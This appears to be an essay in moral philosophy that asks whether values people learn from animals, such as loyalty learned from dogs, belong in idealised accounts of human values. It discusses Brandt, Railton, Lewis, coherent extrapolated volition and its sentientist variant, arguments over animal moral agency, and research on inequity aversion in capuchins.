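# Moral insight from animals in an idealised account of human values

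## The question and the accounts of value behind it

People who have lived with dogs often say the dogs taught them something about loyalty. An owner loses his job and most of his friends, the dog still waits for him at the door, and he comes to think that staying with someone matters even when there is nothing to gain. If there had never been any dogs, would people at their best still hold that value?

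The question arises within a family of theories in moral philosophy. On these theories, what is good or valuable for people depends on what they would value if they had more knowledge, better reasoning and, in most versions, wider experience. The values that a person or group would hold under these improved conditions are their *idealised values*. Anyone who builds such a theory has to specify the improvements, and animals make this hard because living with them seems to have shaped what many people care about. Yet which animals people lived with depended on accidents of evolution and history.

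The dog example raises two questions. The first is whether what people have learned from dogs would still count among their idealised values if dogs had never existed. The second is whether what people would have learned from an animal that never existed also counts. For example, evolution might have produced a social animal that mourns strangers, and people who lived beside it might have learned something that no real animal has taught anyone.

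The value people learned from dogs already exists, so they can examine it and ask whether they might have reached it another way. Nobody can confidently state what the animal that mourns strangers would teach, and one can invent endless other species, some of which would teach opposite lessons. Someone who admits the lessons of every possible species must also admit the lesson of dogs, even in a world where dogs never existed, because dogs would still be a possible species there. But admitting the lesson of dogs doesn't commit anyone to admitting the rest.

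### What the accounts improve, and whether experience is part of it

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives two cases that show why philosophers look past what people want at present. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Someone else has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tasted it. Unlike the woman, who lacks a fact, the second person lacks an experience. The dog owner, before he had a dog, seems more like the second person, because he could have read any number of facts about dogs' loyalty and stayed unmoved.

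Full-information theories hold that a person's good is what they would want if fully informed. Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to the intuitions that a person's good must have some link to what can motivate that person, and that motivations formed with full information are better than those formed in ignorance. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, which holds that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for the person's well-being. The word "acquainted" is important for the question about animals, and later philosophers interpreted it in different ways.

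Roderick Firth's 1952 version is about moral judgments in general and does not start from any particular person. It holds that to call an act right is to say that any *ideal observer* would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The EPFL entry on the theory lists the observer's traits: it knows all nonmoral facts, perceives everything ("omnipercipience"), has no stake in the matter and no passions about it, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth restricts its knowledge to nonmoral facts because an observer who already knew what was right would make the definition circular. Such an observer would know everything about how dogs behave and what they feel. It is less clear that it could learn what the owner learned, because he learned it by being attached to one dog, and Firth's observer is disinterested and dispassionate by definition. The observer has the lesson if it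 can be grasped without that attachment, but may be worse placed than the owner if it can't.

Richard Brandt's account of *informed desires*, from his 1979 book, starts with an actual person and exposes that person's desires to facts and logic. Brandt called the procedure "cognitive psychotherapy". Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person repeatedly confronts a desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or if the treatment would produce it. Brandt deliberately excluded the therapist's prestige, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced feelings, all of which change people in real therapy. This leaves only reflection on information, so wide experience is not itself part of the procedure, though vivid representation is meant to partly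 substitute for it.

According to Velleman (1988), Brandt also limited the information to the science of the person's own day and what publicly accessible evidence supports. This limit matters here because a person in our world has plenty of public evidence about dogs, but a person in a world without dogs has none, and nobody has evidence about what it would be like to live with the animal that mourns strangers.

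The two halves of Brandt's test can also give different results for the same value. The owner is already attached to loyalty, so he needs only to show that the attachment survives. Sennett points out that this is sometimes very easy, since Brandt accepted that a desire is rational if it was learned so firmly in childhood that no information could remove it. (Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, and mentions compulsive eating.) Someone who grew up without dogs has no such attachment to test, so the information would have to produce one, which is much harder.

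Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), added a step that has become standard. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full information about A's constitution, capacities, circumstances and history and the laws that govern them. The result is A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because the improvement has changed A+'s needs. A+ has no use for more information, for instance, while A may badly need some. Rosati (1995) groups Railton's view with those of Sidgwick, Rawls and Brandt as "Ideal Advisor" accounts, and *ideal advisor* is a good name for A+.

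Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and doesn't know it. Milk would make him worse, so Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, would want him to want clear fluids. Railton adds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, including his existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, and that Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects those facts.

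This gives Railton's account a resource that Brandt's lacks. A person in a world without dogs may still have the capacity to come to value loyalty as dog owners do, and A+ knows about that capacity. But A+ advises A for A's actual circumstances, and he might not recommend a value that usually arises from living with dogs when A's world has none. A+ gets experience through vivid knowledge and imagination; Railton does not require him to have lived through anything. Species that never existed are not part of his surroundings, but with unlimited imagination and a full grasp of the relevant laws, he might work out what living with one would do to him.

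*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) gives the most compact statement: a thing of the right category is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis then has to say what valuing is, which things are of the right category, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily. Experience is relevant to the ideal conditions. As Sobel describes Lewis's reasoning, when we are unsure whether something is good, we try to become more fully acquainted with it in imagination, and we trust our reaction more when we have.

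A person can have a disposition that never shows itself. Railton compares being drawn to something with finding sugar sweet. People are built so that sugar, in ordinary circumstances, produces a certain sensation, and this is true even of someone who has never tasted it. If valuing loyalty is like this, then people in a world without dogs have the same disposition as we do but lack the occasion to show it, and on Lewis's definition loyalty is a value for them too. If dogs instead changed what people are disposed to value, loyalty may not be a value for people without them. Lewis denied that his theory implies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but conceded that it comes "too close for comfort".

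These theories do not all define the same thing. Firth analysed moral judgment, while Railton's A+ determines what is non-morally good for a person. Lewis covers value quite generally, as Michael Smith (1989) notes in a companion paper that gives a similar theory of rightness. A dog's owner might claim to have learned from it both that "loyalty makes a life go better" and that "it is wrong to drop a friend who has become a burden", but the first claim is about what is good for a person and the second is about morality, so they belong to different accounts.

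Philosophers also disagree about whether idealisation discovers values or makes them, and the dog question depends on the answer. David Enoch, whom Sobel is answering, compares idealising to maintaining a watch. It makes sense to clean a watch and charge its battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, nothing would need repair. If the worth of loyalty is similarly independent of what people desire, then living with dogs helps people judge it more accurately, and a world without dogs has the same values but somewhat worse access to them. If informed desires make things valuable, taking away the dogs could take away the value as well. Sobel thinks that someone who holds this second view still has good reason to idealise, because information and experience give a person a more accurate idea of what an option would be like, and desires formed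 with that understanding deserve more authority. He compares this to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which one cleanses the palate between flavours without knowing which flavour ought to win. On that reasoning, living with a dog counts because it shows the owner what a loyal bond is like, and any other experience that showed this equally well would do.

How much information an advisor can absorb, and whether one mind could combine so many experiences, is a question about which lessons to admit.

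### Coherent extrapolated volition

The accounts so far idealise one person or one imagined observer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) idealises humankind as a whole. Yudkowsky wanted a goal that the builders of a very powerful AI could safely give it. Part of the debate about lessons from animals took place in discussions of his proposal, usually abbreviated to CEV.

Yudkowsky begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A gives him what he asked for and doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. He calls the distance between Fred's decision and his volition short in this case, because Fred would agree at once if someone told him where the diamond was. At medium distance, Fred would need long education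 and argument before he agreed. At long distance, the present Fred would find his own volition incomprehensible.

CEV is what our wish would be under four improvements, restricted by two conditions on the outcome and two on the procedure:

- *Knew more.* Fred learns where the diamond is. What a dog feels while it waits would be another fact of this sort.
- *Thought faster.* Yudkowsky stretches this to cover thinking better. Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks; with another week's thought he would see, and prefer, a simpler way.
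- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred has decided to kill Steve, out of a hatred that he doesn't admit to, and he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The extrapolation follows the hope.
- *Had grown up farther together.* People change one another, so the extrapolation has to include their dealings with each other.
- *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges.* Sometimes the extrapolation scatters over different outcomes, which Yudkowsky calls *spread*. Where humanity's course is unpredictable in this way, CEV should leave options open.
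- *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere.* This is no simple majority vote. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one of 60%.
- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* Only those desires count that the person would want to have counted.
- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* The procedure may revise or replace itself if that is what people would want.

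The fourth clause invites a reading that would settle the dog question at a stroke, since people did grow up together with dogs. But Yudkowsky explains it entirely in terms of people. The extrapolation should not produce the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell, because part of your predictable life is that you interact with other people, and because social forces contribute to niceness. He adds that CEV may judge some social influences not worth extrapolating, such as trash-talk television. Animals do appear in the essay when he lists practices that might one day horrify us, among them keeping chimpanzees in cages. They figure there as victims of human conduct, and he says nothing of them as company from which people learn. (Whether animals' own wishes should be extrapolated is a separate matter.)

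Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, lists more knowledge, consideration of all the arguments, and better self-knowledge and self-control, and applies them to the humans who currently exist. It has no separate clause about growing up together. Existing humans have already lived with dogs and learned from them, so the value of loyalty can enter CEV as part of what people are like at the start, without any clause about animals. The "knew more" clause would be needed only for people who never lived with dogs, or for species that nobody ever met. The wording leaves open whether knowing more includes knowing what it would be like to live with a merely possible animal.

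### Insight, taste and lesson

An idealised account of human values should not preserve every change that living with a dog makes in a person. An owner may come to enjoy muddy walks, but this is only a change of taste, because he doesn't think he was wrong about mud before. He may also come to think that one should stay with a friend who has nothing left to offer, and in that case he believes he had been missing something.

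Believing that one had been missing something is not enough to make a change of mind an insight. Someone who took a pill that made him think it right to murder children might also feel that he had been missing something. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses such a pill to argue that changing what people think is right does not change what is right. It distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change our minds, such as the pill or a pattern of rotating spirals that in effect hacks the brain. The difference lies in how the change came about, and the theory relies on people's own considered standards to tell good ways of changing one's mind from bad ones.

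A *moral insight* is a change in what someone holds to be valuable or right that corrects an earlier ignorance or error, and that comes about in a way the person would accept, on reflection, as learning. Both sides of the dispute about the watch can accept this definition. Those who believe in independent values can say that an insight brings a person closer to those values. Those who think that informed desires make things valuable can say that it brings a person closer to what they would want with a better understanding. On this second view the distinction between insight and taste is less sharp, because Railton describes ordinary wants as akin to taste. It still exists, because the owner can ask whether his new conviction would survive more knowledge and argument, which he has no need to ask about the mud.

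Usually we cannot tell at first whether an owner has gained an insight from an animal. He may instead have picked up a sentimental error or read his own ideal into the animal. In this report, a *lesson* is a value or moral belief that someone acquired through an animal, whether or not it is correct.

Someone who draws up an idealised account of human values has to make five decisions in order. The first is whether animals take part with wishes of their own or serve only as sources of insight. The second is what a person really learned from an animal, and whether the lesson came from the animal at all. The third is how to state the counterfactual when the species is absent, whether it is a real species imagined not to exist or one that never existed. The fourth is which lessons to admit, and the fifth is how much weight to give each admitted lesson so that it isn't counted twice.

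## Deciding whether animals count as participants or as sources of insight

A chimpanzee in a zoo can enter an account of idealised human values in three ways. It is an *object of concern* if people care how it fares, a *participant* if the account idealises its own wishes and combines them with everyone else's, and a *source of insight* if someone acquires a value through it. The participants make up the *extrapolation base*. As an example of insight, the chimpanzee's keeper might see it sit down beside the loser of a fight, and come to think that comforting someone matters even when you can't put anything right.

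The chimpanzee can have any one of these roles without the others. A visitor may want it out of its cage without wanting to give it a say or having learned anything from it. A chimpanzee that no human has ever met could have a say, though it has taught nobody anything. If chimpanzees could somehow block a project, even people who cared nothing for them might offer them a share in the decision, as states bargain with rivals they dislike. The keeper still has his lesson after the chimpanzee has died, when nobody can help it and a procedure restricted to living beings can't consult it.

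Yudkowsky puts chimpanzees in two of these roles. In his list of possible future horrors, caged chimpanzees are objects of concern. Elsewhere in the same essay, he asks whether chimpanzees should become participants, and leaves the answer to humanity. He raises the question while arguing that CEV should begin with one joint decision rather than a separate wish for each individual. Programmers who chose separate wishes would have to decide permanently, on the first try, who counts as an individual. If they start with the billions of humans alive today, the majority can decide whether to give chimpanzees citizenship in the next round, when the procedure revises itself.

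### The case for giving animals a say from the start

Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that animals should be included from the start. He proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition (SCEV), whose base contains every present and future sentient being that the AI could affect, including animals and any digital minds that can suffer.

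His first premise is that designers can't leave the AI to work out whose wishes count, because a procedure has to begin by consulting somebody. He then imagines two narrower versions of CEV, one that extrapolates only the wishes of the head of the company that builds the AI and one that extrapolates only the wishes of men. After enough reflection, the company head or the men might want to treat everyone else as equals. We would still reject both versions, because there is a real chance that they wouldn't, and the people left out would be harmed. Animals are in the same position under ordinary CEV, since their interests count only as far as idealised humans care about them.

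Moret thinks animals are worse off than the people in his analogy. Humans tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and they already inflict enormous suffering on farmed animals for taste. If men had treated everyone else this way, we would have less trust in an extrapolation of men. Factory farming should likewise lower our trust that extrapolated humans would look after animals.

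The remaining premise is that a civilisation with a very powerful AI might cause far more suffering than Earth has ever contained, by spreading wild animals to other planets or running simulations full of suffering digital minds. Non-humans would be the more likely victims because digital minds are easy to copy, wild populations go on suffering without human involvement, and it is often hard to tell whether such beings suffer at all. Moret concludes that even a modest chance of human indifference gives us very strong *pro tanto* reasons to include the possible victims, meaning reasons that other reasons could outweigh.

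To extrapolate a squirrel, the AI would build a detailed model of its mind, leaving the real squirrel unchanged. It would then give the simulated squirrel more knowledge and more time to think, and see what the simulated squirrel came to want. Moret argues that every sentient being wants at least to have good experiences and avoid bad ones, which gives the extrapolation a starting point. Squirrels can't reflect on their values, but he points out that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either, and that the improvements would supply the missing abilities in both cases. He accepts that we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want.

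This step is shakier than Moret suggests. CEV improves people partly in the direction they hope to go, as with Fred, who wanted to become someone who hates nobody. A squirrel presumably has no hopes about what kind of squirrel to become, so the designer has to choose a direction for it. Yudkowsky raises a similar problem about human infants. If you extrapolated a six-month-old's volition on its own, you might find no wish to become a human adult, because that plan comes from its parents and genes, not its own mind. An extrapolated squirrel's wishes could likewise come more from the designer than from the squirrel.

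The same doubt came up in a 2026 online discussion of which minds one could safely make vastly more intelligent. One participant expected good results from a carefully improved human but guessed that a dolphin or a chimpanzee would turn out quite badly. The participant argued that a mind's preferences about how to become smarter largely determine what it becomes, and that a dolphin probably has few such preferences. The participant was only about 75% confident that humans would be unhappy in a world that was ideal for the animals, and nobody can test the guess. The guess also concerns giving one animal control of the whole future, whereas SCEV would combine the dolphin's wishes with everyone else's.

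Moret relies on this mixing when he considers predators, whose extrapolated wishes might be violent. Their prey would also be in the base, and the wish to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest any being can have, so he expects the prey to prevail. Whether they would depends on how the procedure combines wishes. A 2023 addition to Arbital's page on CEV credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in one method, in which the parties bargain and a randomly chosen party becomes dictator if they fail to agree. If 1% of the population wanted everyone else to suffer, they could extract huge concessions, because nobody else would want to risk a 1% chance of one of them becoming dictator. Cederborg's point was about humans, but adding billions of minds with unknown wishes is unlikely to reduce the problem.

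Under Moret's rule, the AI acts at each moment on the wishes of the beings that exist at that moment, so future beings become participants when they come into existence. He rejects the simpler rule of serving everyone expected to exist after the AI has acted, because an AI that followed it could create vast numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes, satisfy them, and ignore everybody else.

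Another objection is that SCEV would be undemocratic, because most people wouldn't vote for it. Moret replies that this assumes only humans have a claim to representation. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, animals should too. To Roman Yampolskiy's worry that CEV would in effect replace humanity with an enhanced version of itself, Moret answers that the improvements change only the models. We would be replaced only if the better-informed models wanted that, which he finds implausible.

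Still, he isn't sure anyone should attempt SCEV in practice. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and misjudge their suffering through a small error. Trying to impose SCEV on people who strongly preferred CEV could also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

### Why the original proposal includes only humans

In reply to the question "Why not include mammals?", Arbital argues that we could be wrong to think mammals matter in this way, and that including them from the start could make the mistake permanent. If we are right, our extrapolated selves will reach the same conclusion and act on it. Arbital also argues that extrapolated animals might want terrible things even if their welfare matters. For instance, they might outvote the humans and choose a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals.

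The third reply is about fairness among humans, not all of whom care about animals. CEV gives each person a share of influence over the future, and those who want animals protected can use some of theirs to protect them. Building the protection in from the start would let them keep that influence for other purposes, to the disadvantage of people who disagree, and the programmers have no particular reason to favour one side.

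Arbital concedes that the first two replies would also justify leaving out most humans. The AI's builders could be wrong to think they should extrapolate everyone, their own extrapolated selves could add everyone else later, and the wishes of the rest of humanity might include something horrible. So the case for including all humans but no other mammals has to rest on fairness. Other mammals don't sponsor the project, can't decide whether to let it go ahead, and don't get angry at people who try to take over the world. "Every living human" is also meant to be a *Schelling point*, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it is the obvious one.

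Arbital draws the line in the same way for other groups. It excludes dead people. Some of them contributed to the project, and their wishes wouldn't be especially alien, but they are not part of the present political process and can't object. It includes young children and uncontacted tribes, although they have no more power over the project than a dog has. This is because ignoring powerless living people seems nastier than ignoring dead ones, they will be around in the future, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

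Two of these reasons apply to dogs. They will be around in the future, and many owners would take offence on their behalf. The remaining reasons are simplicity and a sense of what would be nasty. Moret points out that extrapolating one person would be simpler still, and that people in the past would have felt no unease about excluding many powerless humans. A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that living humans are the obvious choice. One could as easily propose every creature that can plausibly be extrapolated, every human who has ever lived, or weights based on people's current influence.

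Arbital treats all the sapient beings that may exist elsewhere in the universe much as it treats mammals. Many of these beings might have wishes as alien as those of an ichneumonid wasp, a parasite whose young typically eat other insects alive. Our extrapolated selves can include them later if that is a good idea, and they aren't here to protest being left out.

Arbital and Moret also disagree about how well humans would protect animals that had no say. According to Arbital, most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with such powerful technology, so a small minority who strongly objected should be able to prevent it. This argument is fairly convincing for deliberate cruelty. But Moret is at least as worried about suffering that people cause without noticing, and a minority can only oppose that once someone has detected it.

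*Moral Alignment*, a 2025 forum post about Ronen Bar's proposed alternative to aligning AI with human values, restarted the argument. Defenders of a human-only base said that who gets a say has nothing to do with who matters morally. They argued that you include those whose cooperation you need, and that anyone who cares about animals brings that care along. Critics answered that if power decides who is included, heads of state and AI companies will get far more than an equal share, which isn't what most people mean by CEV.

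One critic imagined a society in which only a quarter of the thinking, feeling beings are human, and thought it plainly wrong for the other three quarters to depend on human goodwill. Another compared basing the account on humans alone to basing it on Americans alone and hoping they would turn out to care about foreigners. Defenders of the human-only approach replied that the question of animals is hard and can wait until people are wiser.

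### Whether our extrapolated selves can add animals later

"We can add them later" is a fairly good answer to the question of whether animals should participate. Idealised humans would know that the procedure had left chimpanzees out. They would also know far more than we do about what chimpanzees feel, and they could consider every argument Moret gives. They could see the point of sharing a vote with chimpanzees without having done so. Starting with only humans also keeps more options open, because animals already in the base would have a say in any later decision to remove them.

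The reply assumes that nothing irreversible happens before idealised humans decide, and that their decision is the right test. In Arbital's version, if our extrapolated selves decide against including mammals, then including them wasn't right. But if the company head's idealised self decided against including the rest of us, we wouldn't conclude that he was right. This is a serious objection to any plan that lets idealised humans determine what happens to every animal on Earth. It is much weaker against an account that only describes what humans would value, because such an account can leave out the chimpanzee's wishes without implying that they don't matter.

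The reply is much weaker for sources of insight. Suppose someone in a world without dogs draws up an account of idealised values. They leave out the experience of living with dogs, assuming that improved people will add it if they turn out to need it. A later round of the procedure will add the experience only if the improved people have judged that it was needed. If they can reach that judgment only by living with dogs, no later round will ever add it. The improved people won't notice anything missing, because they will look over their values and approve of them, as the dog owner might have done before he had a dog.

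Yudkowsky built growing up together into the starting procedure rather than leaving it to later correction, partly for accuracy and partly because company helps to make people nicer. Accuracy is a reason to include dogs when extrapolating people from our world, but not people from a world without dogs. There would be less need to build in human company if a person extrapolated alone could be counted on to discover its value. The argument about niceness would also support building in animal company, even in a world without dogs, if it too improves people in ways they wouldn't discover alone.

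Yudkowsky also leaves open whether different reasonable starting points would lead to the same final procedure. They might converge, in which case leaving out E does no lasting harm. Or each might settle into a different result that is best by its own standards, which he says he could accept as long as the resulting world was a nice place. But the difference matters to someone who wants to know whether loyalty belongs among our idealised values, because starting points with and without dogs might give opposite answers.

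None of this proves that later correction must fail. People might reach J another way, for example by learning much the same thing about loyalty from nursing an aged parent. If "knew more" includes knowing vividly what it is like to live with a dog, the procedure supplies E, or something close to it, from the start. Improved people might also value wide experience in general and seek out unfamiliar companions without knowing in advance what they would learn. This last possibility seems the most promising, but they still wouldn't know which of the endless possible animals to try, and some would teach opposite lessons.

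### Arguments that support a different role

Nearly all the arguments about animals and CEV are about participation, and their conclusions don't necessarily apply to sources of insight. The alien wishes of the ichneumonid wasp are a good reason not to give it a vote, but they don't show that people can't learn anything from watching one. On Arbital's view of fairness, nobody has to represent an animal that never existed, because it can't protest or withdraw its support. But if people would have learned something from that animal, the resulting value would be theirs, and the animal's inability to protest doesn't affect whether that value counts.

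People can make the same mistake in the other direction by arguing that dogs should have a say because they taught us loyalty. Teaching us something isn't enough to justify a say, because people also learn from illness and books, which have no wishes to extrapolate. Dogs may well deserve a say because they can suffer and the outcome affects them, whether or not they have taught anyone anything.

It is also a mistake to conclude that animals should be participants just because their welfare matters, since one can protect an animal's welfare without acting on what an extrapolated version of it would want. Moret avoids this mistake by arguing that humans can't be relied on to protect animals that have no say. Anyone who argues for his conclusion without that premise has shown only that animals matter.

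Giving dogs a say wouldn't secure the owner's lesson either. He learned it from an ordinary dog waiting at the door. An extrapolated dog, with vastly more knowledge and time to think, might have no interest in waiting there. SCEV also admits beings only once they exist, so in a world without dogs its base would contain no dogs, and perhaps nobody who had learned his lesson.

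## Establishing what was learned from an animal

People are often wrong about where they got a belief. The dog owner believes his dog taught him to stay with friends who have nothing left to offer, but he may have learned this from his grandmother and remembered it when he saw the dog at the door. He may also have misread the dog, which could have been waiting for food. To know whether his lesson would survive in a world without dogs, we first have to find out what the dog contributed to it.

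### Four ways a lesson can arise

Learning a new fact about an animal can change what a person cares about. An Austrian cow called Veronika uses both ends of a broom to scratch places she can't otherwise reach, and scientists have rarely seen such flexible tool use outside humans. A farmer who thought cattle needed only food and shelter might hear about Veronika and start to worry that his own cows have nothing to do. He already cared how his cows fared, and now he has a fuller idea of what they need to fare well. A reliable report would be enough to teach him this, without his meeting Veronika.

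An animal's conduct can also serve as an example. *Water and Wing Give Wonder* (Willett 2013) retells the primatologist Frans de Waal's story about Kuni, a bonobo in a British zoo who found a fallen starling, spread its wings and tossed it into the air to help it fly. A nurse who reads this might resolve to help her patients in ways that suit them, since Kuni helped the starling in a way that would be no use to a bonobo. She probably agreed with the principle already, but the story gives her an example she remembers on a busy ward.

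An encounter with an animal can change what a person notices. The philosopher Emmanuel Levinas did forced labour in Germany as a Jewish prisoner of war. In a 1975 essay, *The Name of a Dog, or Natural Rights*, he recalls that the people who passed the prisoners looked at them as if they weren't human. A stray dog, whom the prisoners called Bobby, began to meet them at morning assembly and when they came back from work, jumping up and barking with delight. After a few weeks the guards chased him away. Levinas writes that Bobby had no doubt that the prisoners were men.

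The prisoners knew they were men before Bobby arrived, so he gave them no new information. His greeting made them notice what everyone else was withholding. Philosophers disagree about whether a change like this counts as knowledge. An essay in The Point discusses *Project Nim*, James Marsh's 2011 film about a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among humans and taught to sign. The institute that owned Nim later sold him to a laboratory that tested vaccines. The film shows Nim signing "play" and sprinting off across a field. Later, in the laboratory, the camera lingers on a drawing of the same sign. The essay argues that scenes like these can directly help us understand what the laboratory did to Nim. On the opposing view, nature is ethically neutral and the film only stirs feelings about facts one could have listed. If the essay is right, a list of facts can't replace Bobby's greeting, just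 as it can't replace the taste of pineapple.

A person can also project a human value onto an animal and then believe they learned it from the animal. Willett describes how Barbara Smuts was following a troop of baboons in Tanzania when they stopped and sat silently beside some still pools. Smuts called the scene "baboon sangha", after the Buddhist word for a spiritual community. Willett takes it as a hint that baboons might share in something like contemplative peace. But nobody knows what the baboons were doing. A reader who comes away with a new respect for contemplation may have learned it from Buddhism through Smuts, and might have learned it just as well from a similar description of resting cows.

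These ways of learning can occur together. The dog owner might treat his dog as an example while noticing, for the first time, how it feels when somebody stays.

### Whether the teacher has to be a moral agent

A dog can't be an example of loyalty unless it is loyal in some sense, and philosophers disagree about how far animals can be moral. De Waal argued that human morality grew out of capacities that other primates share, such as empathy and making up after fights. But he didn't think other primates had all of human morality, and Willett quotes his view that "the desire for an internally consistent moral framework is uniquely human".

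In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), Mark Rowlands distinguishes *moral agents*, who are responsible for what they do and so can sensibly be praised or blamed, from *moral subjects*, who at least sometimes act for moral reasons. He thinks many animals may be moral subjects without being moral agents. If a dog comes over to a crying person because it is moved by their distress, it is acting for a good reason even though it can't think about whether the reason is good.

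Christine Korsgaard rejects this in her reply to de Waal in *Primates and Philosophers* (2006). She accepts that animals have purposes and act on them. But a frightened person can also notice that fear is pushing her to run and ask whether she should. Korsgaard locates morality in this ability to step back from a motive and decide whether it justifies the act. On her view, an animal without the ability does nothing morally right or wrong, whether it follows a kind impulse or a cruel one. Animals matter no less on this view, since, as the essay in The Point explains, Korsgaard thinks that recognising a creature as an animal already involves seeing it as deserving respect.

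Rowlands questions what reflection adds. If a desire can drive an animal's behaviour outside its control, a thought about a desire could drive a person's behaviour in the same way, and a further thought about that thought wouldn't help. Korsgaard's defenders can answer that reflection makes the motive the person's own, so others can fairly ask the person to justify it. The disagreement depends on whether someone can act for a reason without being able to ask whether it is a good one.

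Stories about clever animals don't settle this. Willett describes Kanzi, a bonobo whose keepers taught him to use a keyboard of symbols. Kanzi overheard a visitor verbally attacking his caretaker and told another keeper to punish the visitor. When the keeper refused, Kanzi bit off part of the keeper's finger. He apologised only months later, with his head lowered. Willett thinks this suggests pride and shame, and so a grasp of social norms without abstract reasoning. Korsgaard could accept this story and still say that Kanzi never asked whether his anger justified the bite. It also matters that the people who read his lowered head as shame had lived with him for years and were fond of him.

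A teacher doesn't usually have to be a moral agent. Bobby didn't need to understand human dignity to make the prisoners notice its absence. To be an example, an animal needs only the trait that the lesson is about, such as a lasting attachment to one person. Even this isn't always necessary, since Aesop's fables teach through fictional foxes.

Agency matters more when someone relies on an animal's judgment. Suppose a dog growls at a stranger and its owner concludes that the stranger is wicked. The growl supports this conclusion only if the dog can detect wickedness, and the dog may have been reacting to something unrelated, such as the stranger's hat. Agency also limits what an animal can exemplify. If Korsgaard is right, a dog can show what it is like to stay, but not what it is like to consider leaving and decide that one shouldn't.

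### The claim that animals have moral authority

Griffiths, in *The Moral Authority Of Animals*, defends a much stronger view of what animals can teach. She writes that social animals had created cultures full of ethics long before humans appeared, and that people should look to them for help with politics and morality. She begins with a police dog in Florida that bit its handler after he pinned a young man to the ground. Viewers of the video praised the dog for upholding justice. They were relying on the dog's judgment, but it may simply have attacked the most agitated person there.

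Her other examples are more varied. Dwarf mongooses spend longer grooming those that did more guard duty that day, and less time grooming those that have shoved others away from food. At a Dutch zoo, the keepers wouldn't serve dinner until every chimpanzee had come in, and the group beat two adolescents who had kept the others waiting for hours. In Saudi Arabia, baboons reportedly waited by a road for three days and then stoned the car that had killed one of their troop.

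Griffiths expects readers to accuse her of anthropomorphism, attributing human traits to animals that lack them. She answers that we can't be certain about other people's minds either, and that shared ancestry makes it reasonable to infer something about a mammal's mind from its behaviour. She recommends "critical anthropomorphism", which combines empathy with knowledge of what the animal needs and perceives. This seems a sensible way to form a hypothesis, but somebody still has to test it. Researchers have done so for two of her examples of fairness, the capuchin monkey that refuses cucumber and the dog that stops giving its paw.

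### Capuchins and unequal pay

Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal published the capuchin experiment in 2003. They had trained the monkeys to hand back a small stone in exchange for food. Two monkeys sat side by side with a mesh between them, and the experimenter traded with each in turn, 25 times per test. In the equal condition, both monkeys got cucumber. In the unequal condition, the partner got a grape, which capuchins much prefer. In a third condition, the partner got a grape without handing back a stone. In a fourth, there was no partner, and the experimenter put the grape in the empty compartment next door.

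In ordinary trading, the monkeys failed to hand back the stone less than 5% of the time. They refused much more often when a partner got a grape, and most often when the partner got it for nothing. Sometimes they threw the stone or the cucumber out of the chamber. But they also refused more often when the grape went to an empty compartment, where nobody was getting a better deal. Brosnan and de Waal pointed out that refusals fell as the test went on when the compartment was empty, but tended to rise when a partner was present. This is suggestive, but the final experiment had only five monkeys, all female, which was too few to give a statistically significant result on this comparison.

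The monkey may object because another monkey is getting more, a response researchers call *inequity aversion*. Or it may be disappointed because it can see a grape and isn't getting it.

Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, tested both explanations on the original data from 23 studies, with 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. They included only experiments in which an animal could accept or refuse what it was given. Their models estimate how each condition changes the odds of a refusal:

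- **A partner got a better deal.** The odds of refusal rose by about 29%, but the 95% interval ran from a 3% fall to a 72% rise, so the result was not statistically significant.
- **Better food was on show, whoever got it.** The odds rose by about 67%, and this result was significant.
- **A partner got the better food, compared with food merely on show.** The estimated difference was almost exactly zero.

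This favours disappointment. The evidence about capuchins is weaker, because only 43 of the animals were capuchins. For them, the estimated effect of a partner getting a better reward was a 45% rise in the odds of refusal, but the interval ran from a 25% fall to a rise of more than 160%, so the true effect could be large. Ritov and colleagues also allow that animals might care about inequity in more natural settings. They couldn't get the data for seven eligible studies, but only one of those had reported inequity aversion.

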